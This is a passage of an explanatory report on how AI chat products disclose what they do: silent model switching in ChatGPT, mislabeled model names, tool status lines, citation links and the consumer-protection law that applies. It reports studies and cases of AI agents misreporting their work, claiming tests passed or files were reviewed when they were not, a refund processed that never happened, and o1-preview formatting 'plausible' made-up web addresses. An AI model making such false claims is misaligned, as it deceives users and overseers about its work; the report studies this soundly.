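Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a case in which a user benefited from being told what ChatGPT had remembered. A woman asked ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four, but ChatGPT recommended a fifth because of lab results the woman had uploaded earlier. Because ChatGPT cited the results, the nurse could consider them, and agreed that the fifth was a good idea.

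## Model names and silent switching: ChatGPT

A menu in ChatGPT shows a model name, such as GPT-6. Users may reasonably assume that one model with that name writes the answers, and that the same model will answer next week. Because of the name, they may pay for a more expensive plan or check an answer less carefully.

If ChatGPT uses one name for several models and a router chooses among them, the name doesn't fully identify the model that answered. The name is false if the user selected one model and another one answered.

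### One name for several models

Until August 2025, paying users chose from a list of models such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini-high. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, presented the GPT-5 router as a solution to this confusing list. The router sent most messages to a fast model and switched to a reasoning model when a question seemed to need it. "GPT-5" referred to the whole system, which included gpt-5-main, gpt-5-thinking and a smaller "mini" version of each.

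The Edge Singapore describes a test in which GPT-5 counted three b's in "blueberry". When told to "think harder", it apparently switched to its reasoning model and correctly counted two. Someone who saw only the first answer could have concluded that GPT-5 can't count letters.

On launch day the router failed. Altman said that it "was out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). This can happen without any change to the models, because the accuracy a user sees under one name is an average:

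accuracy = (share sent to the reasoning model × its accuracy) + (share sent to the fast model × its accuracy)

Suppose the reasoning model gets 90% of a user's questions right, the fast model gets 60% right, and the router normally sends 40% of the questions to the reasoning model. GPT-5 then gets 72% right. If the router breaks and sends everything to the fast model, its score falls to 60%.

A user who noticed the drop couldn't tell whether GPT-5 itself was disappointing or its router was broken. She also couldn't easily go back to the older models, because OpenAI had removed them from ChatGPT with "no deprecation period at all" (Willison, 2025). OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days.

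Altman also announced changes to the rule for when the router switches models, so some of the weak answers may have come from a router working as designed. He promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

### GPT-4o and the September 2025 switches

In early September 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT would soon switch to reasoning models when a conversation showed signs of acute distress, according to Windows Report's *ChatGPT to Route Sensitive Conversations to Reasoning Models*. Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o found that other models were answering some of their messages.

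Users found evidence of this in the technical data that accompanies ChatGPT's replies. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* describes an investigation, published on X on 27 September, that found ChatGPT was sending some prompts to an undocumented model called "gpt-5-chat-safety".

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Turley said ChatGPT might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". It decided this separately for each message, and the switch was temporary. The Decoder pointed out that this covered more than the acute distress described in OpenAI's earlier announcement. Someone planning a parent's funeral, for example, may be writing about an emotional topic without being in acute distress.

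In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a user on OpenAI's forum objected that GPT-5 was answering while the screen still displayed "GPT‑4o". OpenAI had told users in a help page that they could check which model wrote a response by highlighting the regenerate button below it. Even if this worked for safety switches, users had to suspect a switch and then check each response.

Turley said ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked", but this is a weak safeguard when the router chooses a model for each message. Suppose GPT-5 answers a message about grief and the user then asks, "Which model are you?" The question isn't sensitive, so the router may send it back to GPT-4o. ChatGPT would then correctly answer "GPT-4o", and the user would wrongly conclude that GPT-4o had also written the reply about grief.

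On 3 October, the router began sending sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead of the reasoning model. OpenAI said GPT-5 Instant now handled them just as well and responded faster. In the same entry of its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI repeated that ChatGPT would name the model when asked, but did not say it would notify users of a switch. In February 2026, it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so users could no longer choose the model at the center of the dispute.

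### Reasons to switch and reasons to hide it

OpenAI had good reasons to switch models. Bellan (2025) reports in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* that some ChatGPT models had validated users' delusions. The company also faced a wrongful-death lawsuit over a teenage boy who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o had a reputation for agreeing too readily, and OpenAI had trained the GPT-5 models to answer sensitive questions safely rather than simply refuse.

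Letting users opt out could have defeated the purpose, because a person with a delusion may prefer GPT-4o for agreeing with her, and so would be among the first to turn the protection off. Switching single messages was also a smaller intervention than moving the whole conversation to another model or withdrawing GPT-4o.

But many of the people affected were adults paying for a choice of models. One subscriber complained in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* that the switches affected ongoing work and that there was no way to lock a chat to GPT-4o. A novelist who chose GPT-4o for its style might get a stiff draft of a funeral scene and spend an hour rewriting her prompt, unaware that a different model had written the draft.

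This objection combines two complaints, one about the switch and one about hiding it. OpenAI could have kept the switch and put "Answered by GPT-5" under the reply. The novelist would still not have received the model she paid for, but she would have known why the style had changed. The safety argument for switching therefore does not justify leaving "GPT-4o" on the screen.

Turley gave no reason in the statement for hiding the switch. One plausible reason is that a person in distress might take a notice to mean that the chatbot had judged her or passed her on to someone else, and might then stop talking or learn to phrase things to avoid triggering the router. A small label that names the model without mentioning distress would reduce this risk, although regular users might still work out what it meant.

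In June 2026 Anthropic faced a similar choice over Claude Fable 5, a model with hidden safeguards that altered answers when the company suspected distillation. Researchers objected that this could distort their evaluations, since they might mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic apologized and said it would instead visibly switch such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

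WinBuzzer notes that a visible safeguard may be easier to probe, because anyone trying to get around it can see which attempts trigger it. This is a better reason to hide the switch than any that applies to a grieving ChatGPT user, but Anthropic still decided to show it.

### A Pro label on answers from a smaller model

The clearest reports of a false label come from summer 2026. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month described selecting GPT-5.6 Pro and getting fast, poor answers. Data from OpenAI's server listed "gpt-5-6-pro" as the selected model but "gpt-5-5-mini" as the "resolved" one. One user reported that the reply identified the model as GPT-5.5 mini while the screen still displayed Pro.

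In August, users who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol, the model below Pro, reported the same problem. One wrote that hovering over a message still showed "5.6 Sol used". If so, the display meant to let users check the model was also wrong.

These reports come from users, and OpenAI has not publicly explained what "resolved" means in this data. But many people described the same mismatch, and one wrote that OpenAI's support staff had acknowledged it. In the thread's final reply, someone apparently from OpenAI staff said the company had worked on improving the behavior and that access to some models may be limited "based on account activity, even when a paid subscription is active", but declined to give details.

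The reply suggests that at least some of the downgrades were deliberate. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting model feature access* lists failed logins and access from unknown locations as possible reasons for a "temporary downgrade", and says that users "may" receive a notification. In a related thread, *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, one user went four days without notice before a banner warned of suspicious activity on the account.

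OpenAI has some reason not to tell a thief that it has detected a stolen account. But the account's owner sees the same false label and may waste money because of it. One subscriber reported spending $500 in a month on plans for several accounts, trying to get the Pro model to work. A notice that account activity had triggered a restriction might have saved the subscriber most of that money.

### Whether users can tell

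There seem to be no controlled experiments on whether chatbot users notice a change of model. The forum threads show that some people do, but people who didn't notice had no reason to post.

Users who noticed a switch often did so from the timing. Pro normally takes a long time to answer, so they became suspicious when replies began almost immediately, with no "Thought for…" message. Timing would not help if the substitute model were as slow as the original, or if the user had chosen a fast model to begin with.

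One subscriber tried a more careful test, sending the same prompt in five new conversations, one for each thinking level. The answers were ranked without their labels. Extra High came first and Pro last, behind even Instant. That is consistent with a hidden downgrade, but one answer per level isn't enough to show it, because the same model's answers to a prompt can vary in quality. The subscriber acknowledged that quality alone doesn't establish which model answered.

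Users can also suspect a switch that never happened. Another person in the discussion was sure that OpenAI swaps models in Codex without leaving a trace in the data, because Codex did worse on a benchmark through a subscription than through the API. Different settings could explain the difference in scores. Once people learn that a model label can be false, they have reason to doubt it after every bad answer, even when the answer came from the model named.

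The votes in the French chatbot arena can't show whether a model's name affects how people rate its answers, because the site names the models only after the vote. If the site revealed the names beforehand to a random half of its visitors, the difference between the two groups' votes would measure the effect.

### Labels and notices in late 2026

OpenAI has reduced the router's role. In March 2026 it made automatic switching between Instant and Thinking an optional setting for paying users, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for both quick replies and longer reasoning. On these plans, ChatGPT now stays on Instant when the user has selected it, even if the user asks it to "think harder"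 as in the blueberry test.

The name "GPT-6" still covers several models. The table combines OpenAI's help page with OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

| Plan and setting | Model that answers |
|---|---|
| Paid plans from Plus upwards, Instant to Extra High | GPT-6 Sol |
| Pro setting, on eligible plans | GPT-6 Astra |
| Free and Go plans | GPT-6 Luna in the release notes, GPT-5.6 Luna on the help page |

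The menu shows "GPT-6" without the word "Sol". This is probably harmless for most people, because the plan and the setting determine the model. But someone on a free plan who reads that GPT-6 did well on a test may not realize that the result came from Astra. The two documents also disagree about which model free users get, perhaps because OpenAI updated one before the other.

Names can also stay the same while the model changes. On 16 March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant without renaming it. Sometimes the model that answers isn't in the menu. That same month, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking, but did not let them select it.

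OpenAI's help page for GPT-6 still includes the sentence "ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety". The page does not mention notifying users of a switch or letting them turn switching off. Subscribers on the $200 plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro automatically get GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium. OpenAI says ChatGPT shows the reset time for an allowance when it is available, but doesn't say whether ChatGPT labels each answer from the substitute model.

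Anthropic promises more. When a safety check stops a request to one of its newest models, Claude can send it to a less capable model. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. If users turn switching off, Claude pauses the conversation when a check stops a request, and they can edit the message or choose the other model themselves.

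This lets Anthropic keep the safeguard without overriding the user's choice of model. It suits requests about malware or toxins, where getting no answer is acceptable. It would suit the conversations in the GPT-4o dispute less well, because a person in crisis might be left with a paused chat. An automatic switch with a label is probably better for that person.

Even a visible switch can be confusing. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so a user may see a notice because of text she never typed. After the switch, the menu stays on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation. The name on the screen is accurate, but a user who misses the notice may keep using the weaker model long after the flagged request.

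## Tool steps and citations

When a chatbot searches the web, opens a file or runs code, the screen usually shows a short line such as "Searched the web". The reply may also describe the work, and links beside it suggest where the facts came from. Users can check some of these displays themselves, which they can rarely do with a reasoning summary or a model name.

### Status lines and the model's own account

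The product's software runs each tool call and records it in a log. If the software builds its status lines from this log, "Ran tests" appears only when a test command has run. The model's own description of its work has no such link to the log, so it can appear whether or not the software has acted, just as a chatbot can reply that it has forgotten something when nothing has been deleted.

Suppose a programmer asks for a bug fix and sees one of these lines:

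- Ran tests: 14 passed
- I ran the tests and all 14 passed.

The software would write the first line after the tests finished, and the model would write the second. But a model can also produce the first line word for word, including the check mark, so the programmer could recognize a genuine status line only by its color or position on the screen.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding assistants' final reports with their logs in 5,851 sessions with real developers. In one session, the assistant reported "All tests pass", but it had only read files and searched the test files for text. A status line such as "Ran several commands" would have been true but seemed to confirm the false claim.

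A real tool call can also give the wrong impression. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.4 Thinking lists a test for "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", a deceptive behavior OpenAI had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. Judging by the name, the calculator does run, so a status line about it would be accurate.

Reports also leave out most of the work. The typical session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data had 59 actions, and the typical report contained four claims. Reports covered 9.4% of the actions on average. Few people would want a report as long as the log, but about a third of the claims were about outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed", which a list of actions often can't confirm.

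Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also argue that when an assistant departs from its plan, its report drifts back towards the plan. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types and calculated:

drift = share of the report that fits the plan − share of the report that fits the log

Suppose an assistant plans to read, edit and test, but it reads, edits and reads again. If it then reports an edit and a test, both steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so the drift is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Across 2,327 sessions, drift was higher when the assistant had carried out less of its plan, with a correlation of 0.55.

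Part of this correlation follows from how drift is calculated. If an assistant carries out its whole plan in order, anything in the report that fits the plan also fits the log, so drift can't be above zero. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

### False claims of finished work

In April 2025 the research organization Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 described running code it had no way to run. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI traced o3's false claims about its actions to training in which graders rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure.

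Newer models still make false claims. Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models five tasks that required reviewing a set of files, such as checking a billing service for security flaws. The files were short enough for each model to take in all at once. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it reached the model, but in 67.9% of runs the model left at least one file unread.

A separate AI judge then compared each final report with the record of which files the model had read. In 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, the model either claimed to have read everything or did not mention that it hadn't. The table shows five of the models.

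| Model | Runs with an unread file | Claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| All 12 models | 774 of 1,140 | 409 | 213 | 152 |

The false claims hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Models that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for models that had read something from every file. Models that admitted a gap in their review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users would have known to keep looking.

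The three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after changing its training, were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The change targeted impossible tasks and may still have helped with those, but these reviews were possible, only tedious.

The rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Smyth and colleagues made the tasks more demanding after simpler ones failed to produce the behavior reliably. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude. Results can differ greatly between tests. Fable 5 was misleading in 40 of 100 runs of the file reviews, but in an Anthropic test cited by Digital Applied (2026), it wrote dishonest code summaries 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

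False claims also occur in customer service. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analyzed simulated conversations in which a database showed whether the AI had done what the customer asked. In one, the AI said it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it. Such false claims made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks. Most attempts succeeded, so these cases were about one in ten of all airline and retail conversations.

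False claims made up only 3% of failures in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that such checks may discourage false claims. But the telecom tasks also differed in other ways, so testing the idea would require more settings with independent checks.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 real coding sessions, some of which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used. It identifies 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the assistant had done. In 22.58% of these, the assistant had misreported its own work. The count leaves out false claims that the developer didn't notice or didn't mention.

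Misreporting's share of these episodes grew between February 2025 and April 2026, although the overall rate of episodes fell. When Tang and colleagues analyzed command-line tools and assistants built into code editors separately, the growth was not statistically significant in either group. The overall growth may partly reflect the spread of command-line tools, where misreporting made up a larger share of episodes.

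### The missing file names in Claude Code

A user who suspects that a review is incomplete can compare it with the list of files the model opened. Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code gave each file its own line, with its name and the number of lines read. According to *Claude Code hid file-access data* (Sawers, 2026), version 2.1.20 replaced these lines with a count, such as "Read 3 files", and moved the details behind a keyboard shortcut.

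After a blogger complained that Anthropic was dumbing the product down, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, explained the switch to a shorter display on Hacker News under the name bcherny. He said that when Claude Code launched, the model could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. It could now run for minutes, hours or even days, and users said the output was overwhelming. Anthropic had tried the shorter display internally for over a month, he said, and most users preferred it.

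The critics wanted the file names so they could intervene early. One executive who works across a large codebase wanted to see in the first three seconds whether Claude was looking in the right place, and then move on to another task. Another user asked, "What useful information is imparted by 'Read 4 files'?" A count can help someone who asked for a review of twelve files notice that Claude read only four, but it doesn't show whether those were the right files.

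Anthropic responded by changing an existing setting, verbose mode, to show file names and leave further detail behind the shortcut. This was roughly what the critics had asked for, but many still said they didn't want verbose mode, apparently because they expected it to produce as much text as before. Cherny agreed that Anthropic should probably have renamed it.

"Read 3 files" is true, and the shorter display probably suits most people. The missing file names mattered to the critics because they would have acted on them. A compromise seems easy, since a third-party add-on, *Show File in Collapsed Read*, puts the names in brackets after the count and shortens the list when there are more than three. According to its description, Claude Code already shows the names while it works and discards them when the line collapses. A user of the code editor Cursor described the same thing in the forum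 thread *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*, although Cursor's support staff suspected that an add-on was causing it.

Anthropic had shortened the display but not the log. The log on the user's computer still contained a readable record of each file, but Claude Code stores the model's reasoning there only in encrypted form. Sawers describes claude-devtools, a free program that a developer built to read these logs and display every step.

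### What a citation link establishes

A link beside a sentence can lead a reader to believe any of the following:

- The page exists, which she can confirm by clicking.
- The product opened the page, which the tool log would show.
- The page supports the sentence, which she can judge only by finding the relevant passage.
- The model took the information from the page, which she can't check at all.

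A link by itself shows only that the product named a page. Futurism's *Scheming AI* describes OpenAI's o1-preview preparing a list of references. Its reasoning included a note that it could not retrieve real web addresses, "so should format plausible ones". A product avoids this error if it takes its links from its search log, but a page it has opened may still not support the sentence that cites it. For example, a museum's website might give only its summer hours when the reply is about December.

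To measure how well links support a product's answers, researchers need two rates:

accuracy of links = links that support their sentence ÷ all links

coverage = factual sentences that a link supports ÷ all factual sentences

If a reply has five factual sentences, three of them have one link each, and two of those links support their sentences, its accuracy is 67% (two of three links) but its coverage is only 40% (two of five sentences). A product could raise its accuracy by linking only its safest claims, but this would probably lower its coverage.

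*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation by Liu and others in which people checked popular AI search engines and found that responses often contained inaccurate sources and unsupported statements. That evaluation predates the models now in use, so its rates may not apply to today's search products.

### Links, trust and wrong answers

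People may trust an answer more because it has links, even if they never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT ten questions each and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no links, while others saw one or five. For some of those who saw links, the links led to pages from other participants' questions instead of relevant ones.

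People gave higher trust ratings to answers with links. Even irrelevant links raised trust, though less than relevant ones. Five links raised trust no more than one did. The answers with links took slightly longer to arrive, which may have affected the ratings a little.

The researchers' software sent each finished answer to Google and attached the top results, so even the relevant links were not the sources of the answers. Participants may have taken the links to mean that ChatGPT had consulted those pages, but Ding and colleagues did not ask them about this.

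Participants checked the links for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. Ding and colleagues recorded these checks from mouse movements, and hovering over a link revealed its address, so even fewer people may have read the linked page. Participants trusted the answers less when they checked the citations, but they may have checked because they already had doubts.

This experiment can't show whether links lead people to accept wrong answers, because it did not compare trust in right and wrong ones. Kim and colleagues made that comparison, after first watching 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions. Participants looked for sources to verify the details, and took contradictions in an explanation as a sign that the answer was unreliable.

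The researchers then tested these features in an experiment with 308 people, who used a fictional AI called Theta to help answer difficult questions that each had one right answer. Theta's answers were either right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations, so differences between people could not explain the results. ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity had generated Theta's responses in advance.

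| What Theta added to its answer | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | Higher | Higher |
| Sources | Higher, but less so than with an explanation | Lower |

People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contained contradictions than when the explanation was consistent or there was no explanation. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that most people notice a contradiction in a model's reasoning. But the contradictions in Theta's explanations arose naturally, and a company can't rely on its model to contradict itself whenever it is wrong.

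Sources and explanations had opposite effects on how much people relied on wrong answers, but both made people more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, even irrelevant links raised trust, while in Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources helped people resist wrong answers. These results are compatible. Kim and colleagues asked people to find the right answer to a hard question, which gave them a reason to open a source. Ding and colleagues' participants only had to rate their trust, and most didn't check the links. Links may therefore help people resist wrong answers if they open them, and otherwise just raise their trust.

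### What checking costs

The table shows how a user can check each kind of display.

| Display | How to check it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| "Read 3 files" | Expand the line or open the log | A keystroke, if the product offers the details |
| "All tests pass" | Find the test command in the log, or run the tests again | Some technical knowledge, and minutes or longer |
| "I've processed your refund" | Look at the account | Possibly days of waiting |
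| A link | Open the page and find the passage | Perhaps a minute or two for each claim |

At two minutes per link, a user would need 24 minutes to check a reply with twelve links, and they may have used a chatbot to save time.

Users can open logs easily, but reading them is tiring. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews with 17 developers, who mostly made spot checks instead of reviewing everything. In another study they cite, researchers built an interface to help people find errors in an AI's steps. It improved their confidence more than their accuracy.

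Asking a second chatbot to check the first is of limited use. Advani gave AI judges the full conversations and asked whether the AI had completed the task. Shown one false claim of success and one real success, the best judge would find the false one more suspicious about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence that the task was complete. A much simpler program that Advani trained on labelled examples reached 83%, but users don't have labelled examples to train one.

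The company that runs the product can check more easily because it already has the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces mark claims about outcomes when the log contains no action that could have verified them. For example, the screen could show "No test command ran in this session" under "All tests pass".

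## Disclosure: what the law requires and what has been proposed

Laws written for AI mostly require companies to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and rarely require them to describe what it is doing. A false "Searching the web" line or an unlabelled reasoning summary therefore falls mainly under older rules against misleading consumers.

### The American test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission enforces the main American rule, a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business conduct. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) explained what it has to find before it calls a practice deceptive:

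- A claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone was actually misled.
- It is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect which product people choose or how they use it.

The FTC judges the overall impression, so small print may not correct a false headline. A practice is deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers", so an interpretation can be reasonable even if most people don't share it. But a company isn't liable for every odd reading. For example, an American bakery can sell "Danish pastry" even though a few people may believe that it all comes from Denmark.

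An AI company could defend "Thinking…" in the same way. The defense holds, as it does for "Danish", if only a handful of users take the word to mean that the chatbot has a mind, but it fails if a quarter of them do. Nobody seems to have measured the share.

### A reasoning summary under the heading "thinking"

Claude Code's "extended thinking" text is a harder case. The text is a summary by a different model, and its heading makes no explicit claim about who wrote it. The FTC would have to show that the display implies the model doing the task wrote the text while it worked.

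The FTC can sometimes infer an implied claim from the display itself, including its wording and layout. In other cases it wants outside evidence, such as a survey or a "copy test", in which people view an advertisement and report what they understood from it. In 1976 it dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods on sale in Alaska because nobody had shown that buyers thought Alaska Natives had made them by hand. A complaint about an unmarked summary might fail for the same reason if the FTC had no survey.

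Such a survey would be cheap, and there are signs that it would find users mistaking summarized reasoning for the raw text. Even specialists have recorded Claude's reasoning text as raw, so a company would struggle to call that mistake unreasonable. Anthropic could reply that it disclosed the summarizing to developers, but the FTC warns that disclosures elsewhere do not necessarily correct a misleading impression.

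Materiality is the hardest element to prove. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material but uses "special caution" with implied ones. Evidence it accepts includes a reliable survey, credible testimony, and a higher price than that of a comparable product without the feature. Price doesn't help much here, because customers pay for a model that reasons and get one whether the screen shows the trace, a summary or nothing.

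The experiments don't help much either. The legal question is whether people would act differently if they knew that the text was a summary. Fernandes and colleagues instead compared showing people a summary with showing them no reasoning, and found that summaries raised trust without changing how many problems people solved. An experiment that changed only the heading could answer the legal question.

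Materiality would be easier to show for some customers. A company that bought a coding assistant because it needed an audit trail might have chosen another product if it had known the readable reasoning was a summary. The FTC does not question such preferences, so it would not have to decide whether the model's own text is a better record. It also presumes materiality if the seller intended to make the implied claim, or should have known that customers needed the missing information. The seller's internal emails about the choice of heading could therefore be stronger evidence than a survey.

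Other displays would be simpler to judge.

| Display | What it claims | Is it material? |
|---|---|---|
| "Pro" on an answer from a smaller model | Explicit, and false if the subscribers' reports are right | Presumed, and Pro costs more |
| "Searching the web" when no search ran | Explicit and false | Presumed |
| A summary headed "extended thinking" | Implied: the model wrote this while working | Needs evidence |
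| "Thinking…" beside a pulsing dot | Perhaps implied: the chatbot has a mind | Needs evidence |

A chatbot's own false statements, such as "I've processed your refund", raise the further question of whether a company is responsible for words that no employee wrote. In a similar case in 2024, Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that it was not responsible for what its website's chatbot had told a customer about fares. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. The decision doesn't bind American regulators, but it is difficult to see why a company should escape responsibility for a false message because software wrote it.

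### European rules on unfair practices

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive sets a test similar to the American one. A practice is misleading if it gives false information, or if its presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even if every fact is correct. It must also be likely to lead that consumer to make a "transactional decision" she would not otherwise have made. Omitting important information can break the same rule.

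The extended-thinking heading again fits the part about misleading presentation better than the part about decisions, but European authorities define decisions broadly. Under the European Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive, continuing to use a service counts as a decision. Italy's competition authority treats the choice to use a chatbot as a commercial decision even when the chatbot is free, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026). An Italian case would therefore not require a purchase, but it would still require some reason to think that an accurate heading would lead average users to choose differently.

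The Italian Competition Authority (2026) has applied these rules to three chat products, from DeepSeek, Mistral and the Turkish company behind NOVA AI. It investigated whether they had warned users clearly enough about hallucinations, which are false or invented statements in a model's output. According to BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, the authority considered DeepSeek's warning, "AI-generated, for reference only", too generic.

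The authority closed all three cases without finding an infringement, after the companies promised changes. DeepSeek agreed to a permanent Italian banner by the chat box and an extra warning inside answers on medical, legal or financial subjects. Mistral agreed to a banner stating that its chatbot may make errors. If a company breaks its promises, the authority can reopen the case and impose a fine of up to €10 million.

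The NOVA AI case came closest to a dispute about what the underlying system does. NOVA AI gives users access to models from several companies, and the authority found that people could not tell whether it combined those models' answers or just passed them on. It passes them on, and the company agreed to make this clear. However, PPC Land reports that the new tagline includes the phrase "efficiency of use through aggregation". The company means that it offers several models in one place, but readers could think that NOVA AI combines their answers.

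### Enforcement over a display of process

There seem to be no published cases in which a regulator has punished an AI company for a false thinking indicator, reasoning summary or tool step. The nearest precedent is the free "PC Health Check" offered by Office Depot, an American office-supply chain, which appeared to scan customers' computers for malware. The FTC charged in 2019 that the program reported signs of malware, whatever the scan found, if the customer had answered yes to any of a few questions asked beforehand, such as whether the computer had become slow.

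Office Depot suspended the program in late 2016 after a television station reported that stores claimed to detect malware on brand-new computers. According to the FTC, the settlements required Office Depot to pay $25 million and its software supplier, Support.com, to pay $10 million.

In the Office Depot case, the screen displayed a process that had not produced the result beside it. A chatbot does the same when it reports passing tests that it never ran. The display was obviously material there, because stores used the results to sell repairs. A chatbot's false status line usually leads to no separate sale, so the FTC would have to rely on the presumption that explicit claims are material or find some other effect on what users do.

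The FTC's earlier AI initiatives mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what a product could do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement under which a company may deceive consumers if it distorts its system's output to serve undisclosed ideological objectives. The proposal is mainly a response to state laws, such as Colorado's, that the FTC believes push companies to distort output in this way.

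The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) suggests that a company can avoid deception by making clear that it puts other objectives ahead of those its customers requested or would expect. That reasoning could extend to Anthropic's hidden safeguards against distillation in Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's unannounced switches from GPT-4o, which both arguably pursued such objectives. Neither objective was ideological, so it is unclear whether the FTC would apply the statement to either case.

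### The duty to disclose that it is an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is the most important new disclosure rule for chat products. It has applied since 2 August 2026, and it has several parts:

- A company that supplies a chatbot must design it so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- A company whose system generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a way that software can detect.
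- Organizations that use AI to recognize emotions or sort people by biometric traits must inform the people affected.
- Organizations that publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, must label them. Text that a human has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for is exempt.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, gave companies more time to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems that were on the market before 2 August. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this grace period ran until 2 December 2026 and did not cover the duty to tell users they are interacting with an AI. All Article 50 duties therefore now apply to both old and new systems. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small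 firms.

None of these duties requires a chatbot to explain how it produced an answer. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the notice to users must convey the "artificial, non-human nature" of the other party. A machine-readable mark that only identifies text as AI-generated doesn't show whether a reader has the reasoning trace or a summary of it, since both are AI-generated.

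The Commission says one purpose of the notice to users is to avoid overreliance. The notice is an indirect way to do this. "You are interacting with an AI system" contradicts the belief that a human writes the answers, but not the far more common belief that the chatbot looks them up in a database.

The European Commission comes closer to calling for disclosure of process in its advice on AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings. It wants agents to disclose whom they are acting for. They should also identify themselves as AI to the person instructing them at key steps, such as when they report results or rely on another AI system's output, but they don't have to list what they did.

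California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and also focuses on telling users that the chatbot is an AI. The operator must make this clear if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must repeat the disclosure at least every three hours and suggest a break.

SB 243 requires operators to describe one process. They must have a procedure for conversations about suicide and publish details of it on their websites. Users could learn from these details what a company generally does in such conversations, but not whether it had just done so in their own.

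### Duties to describe a process

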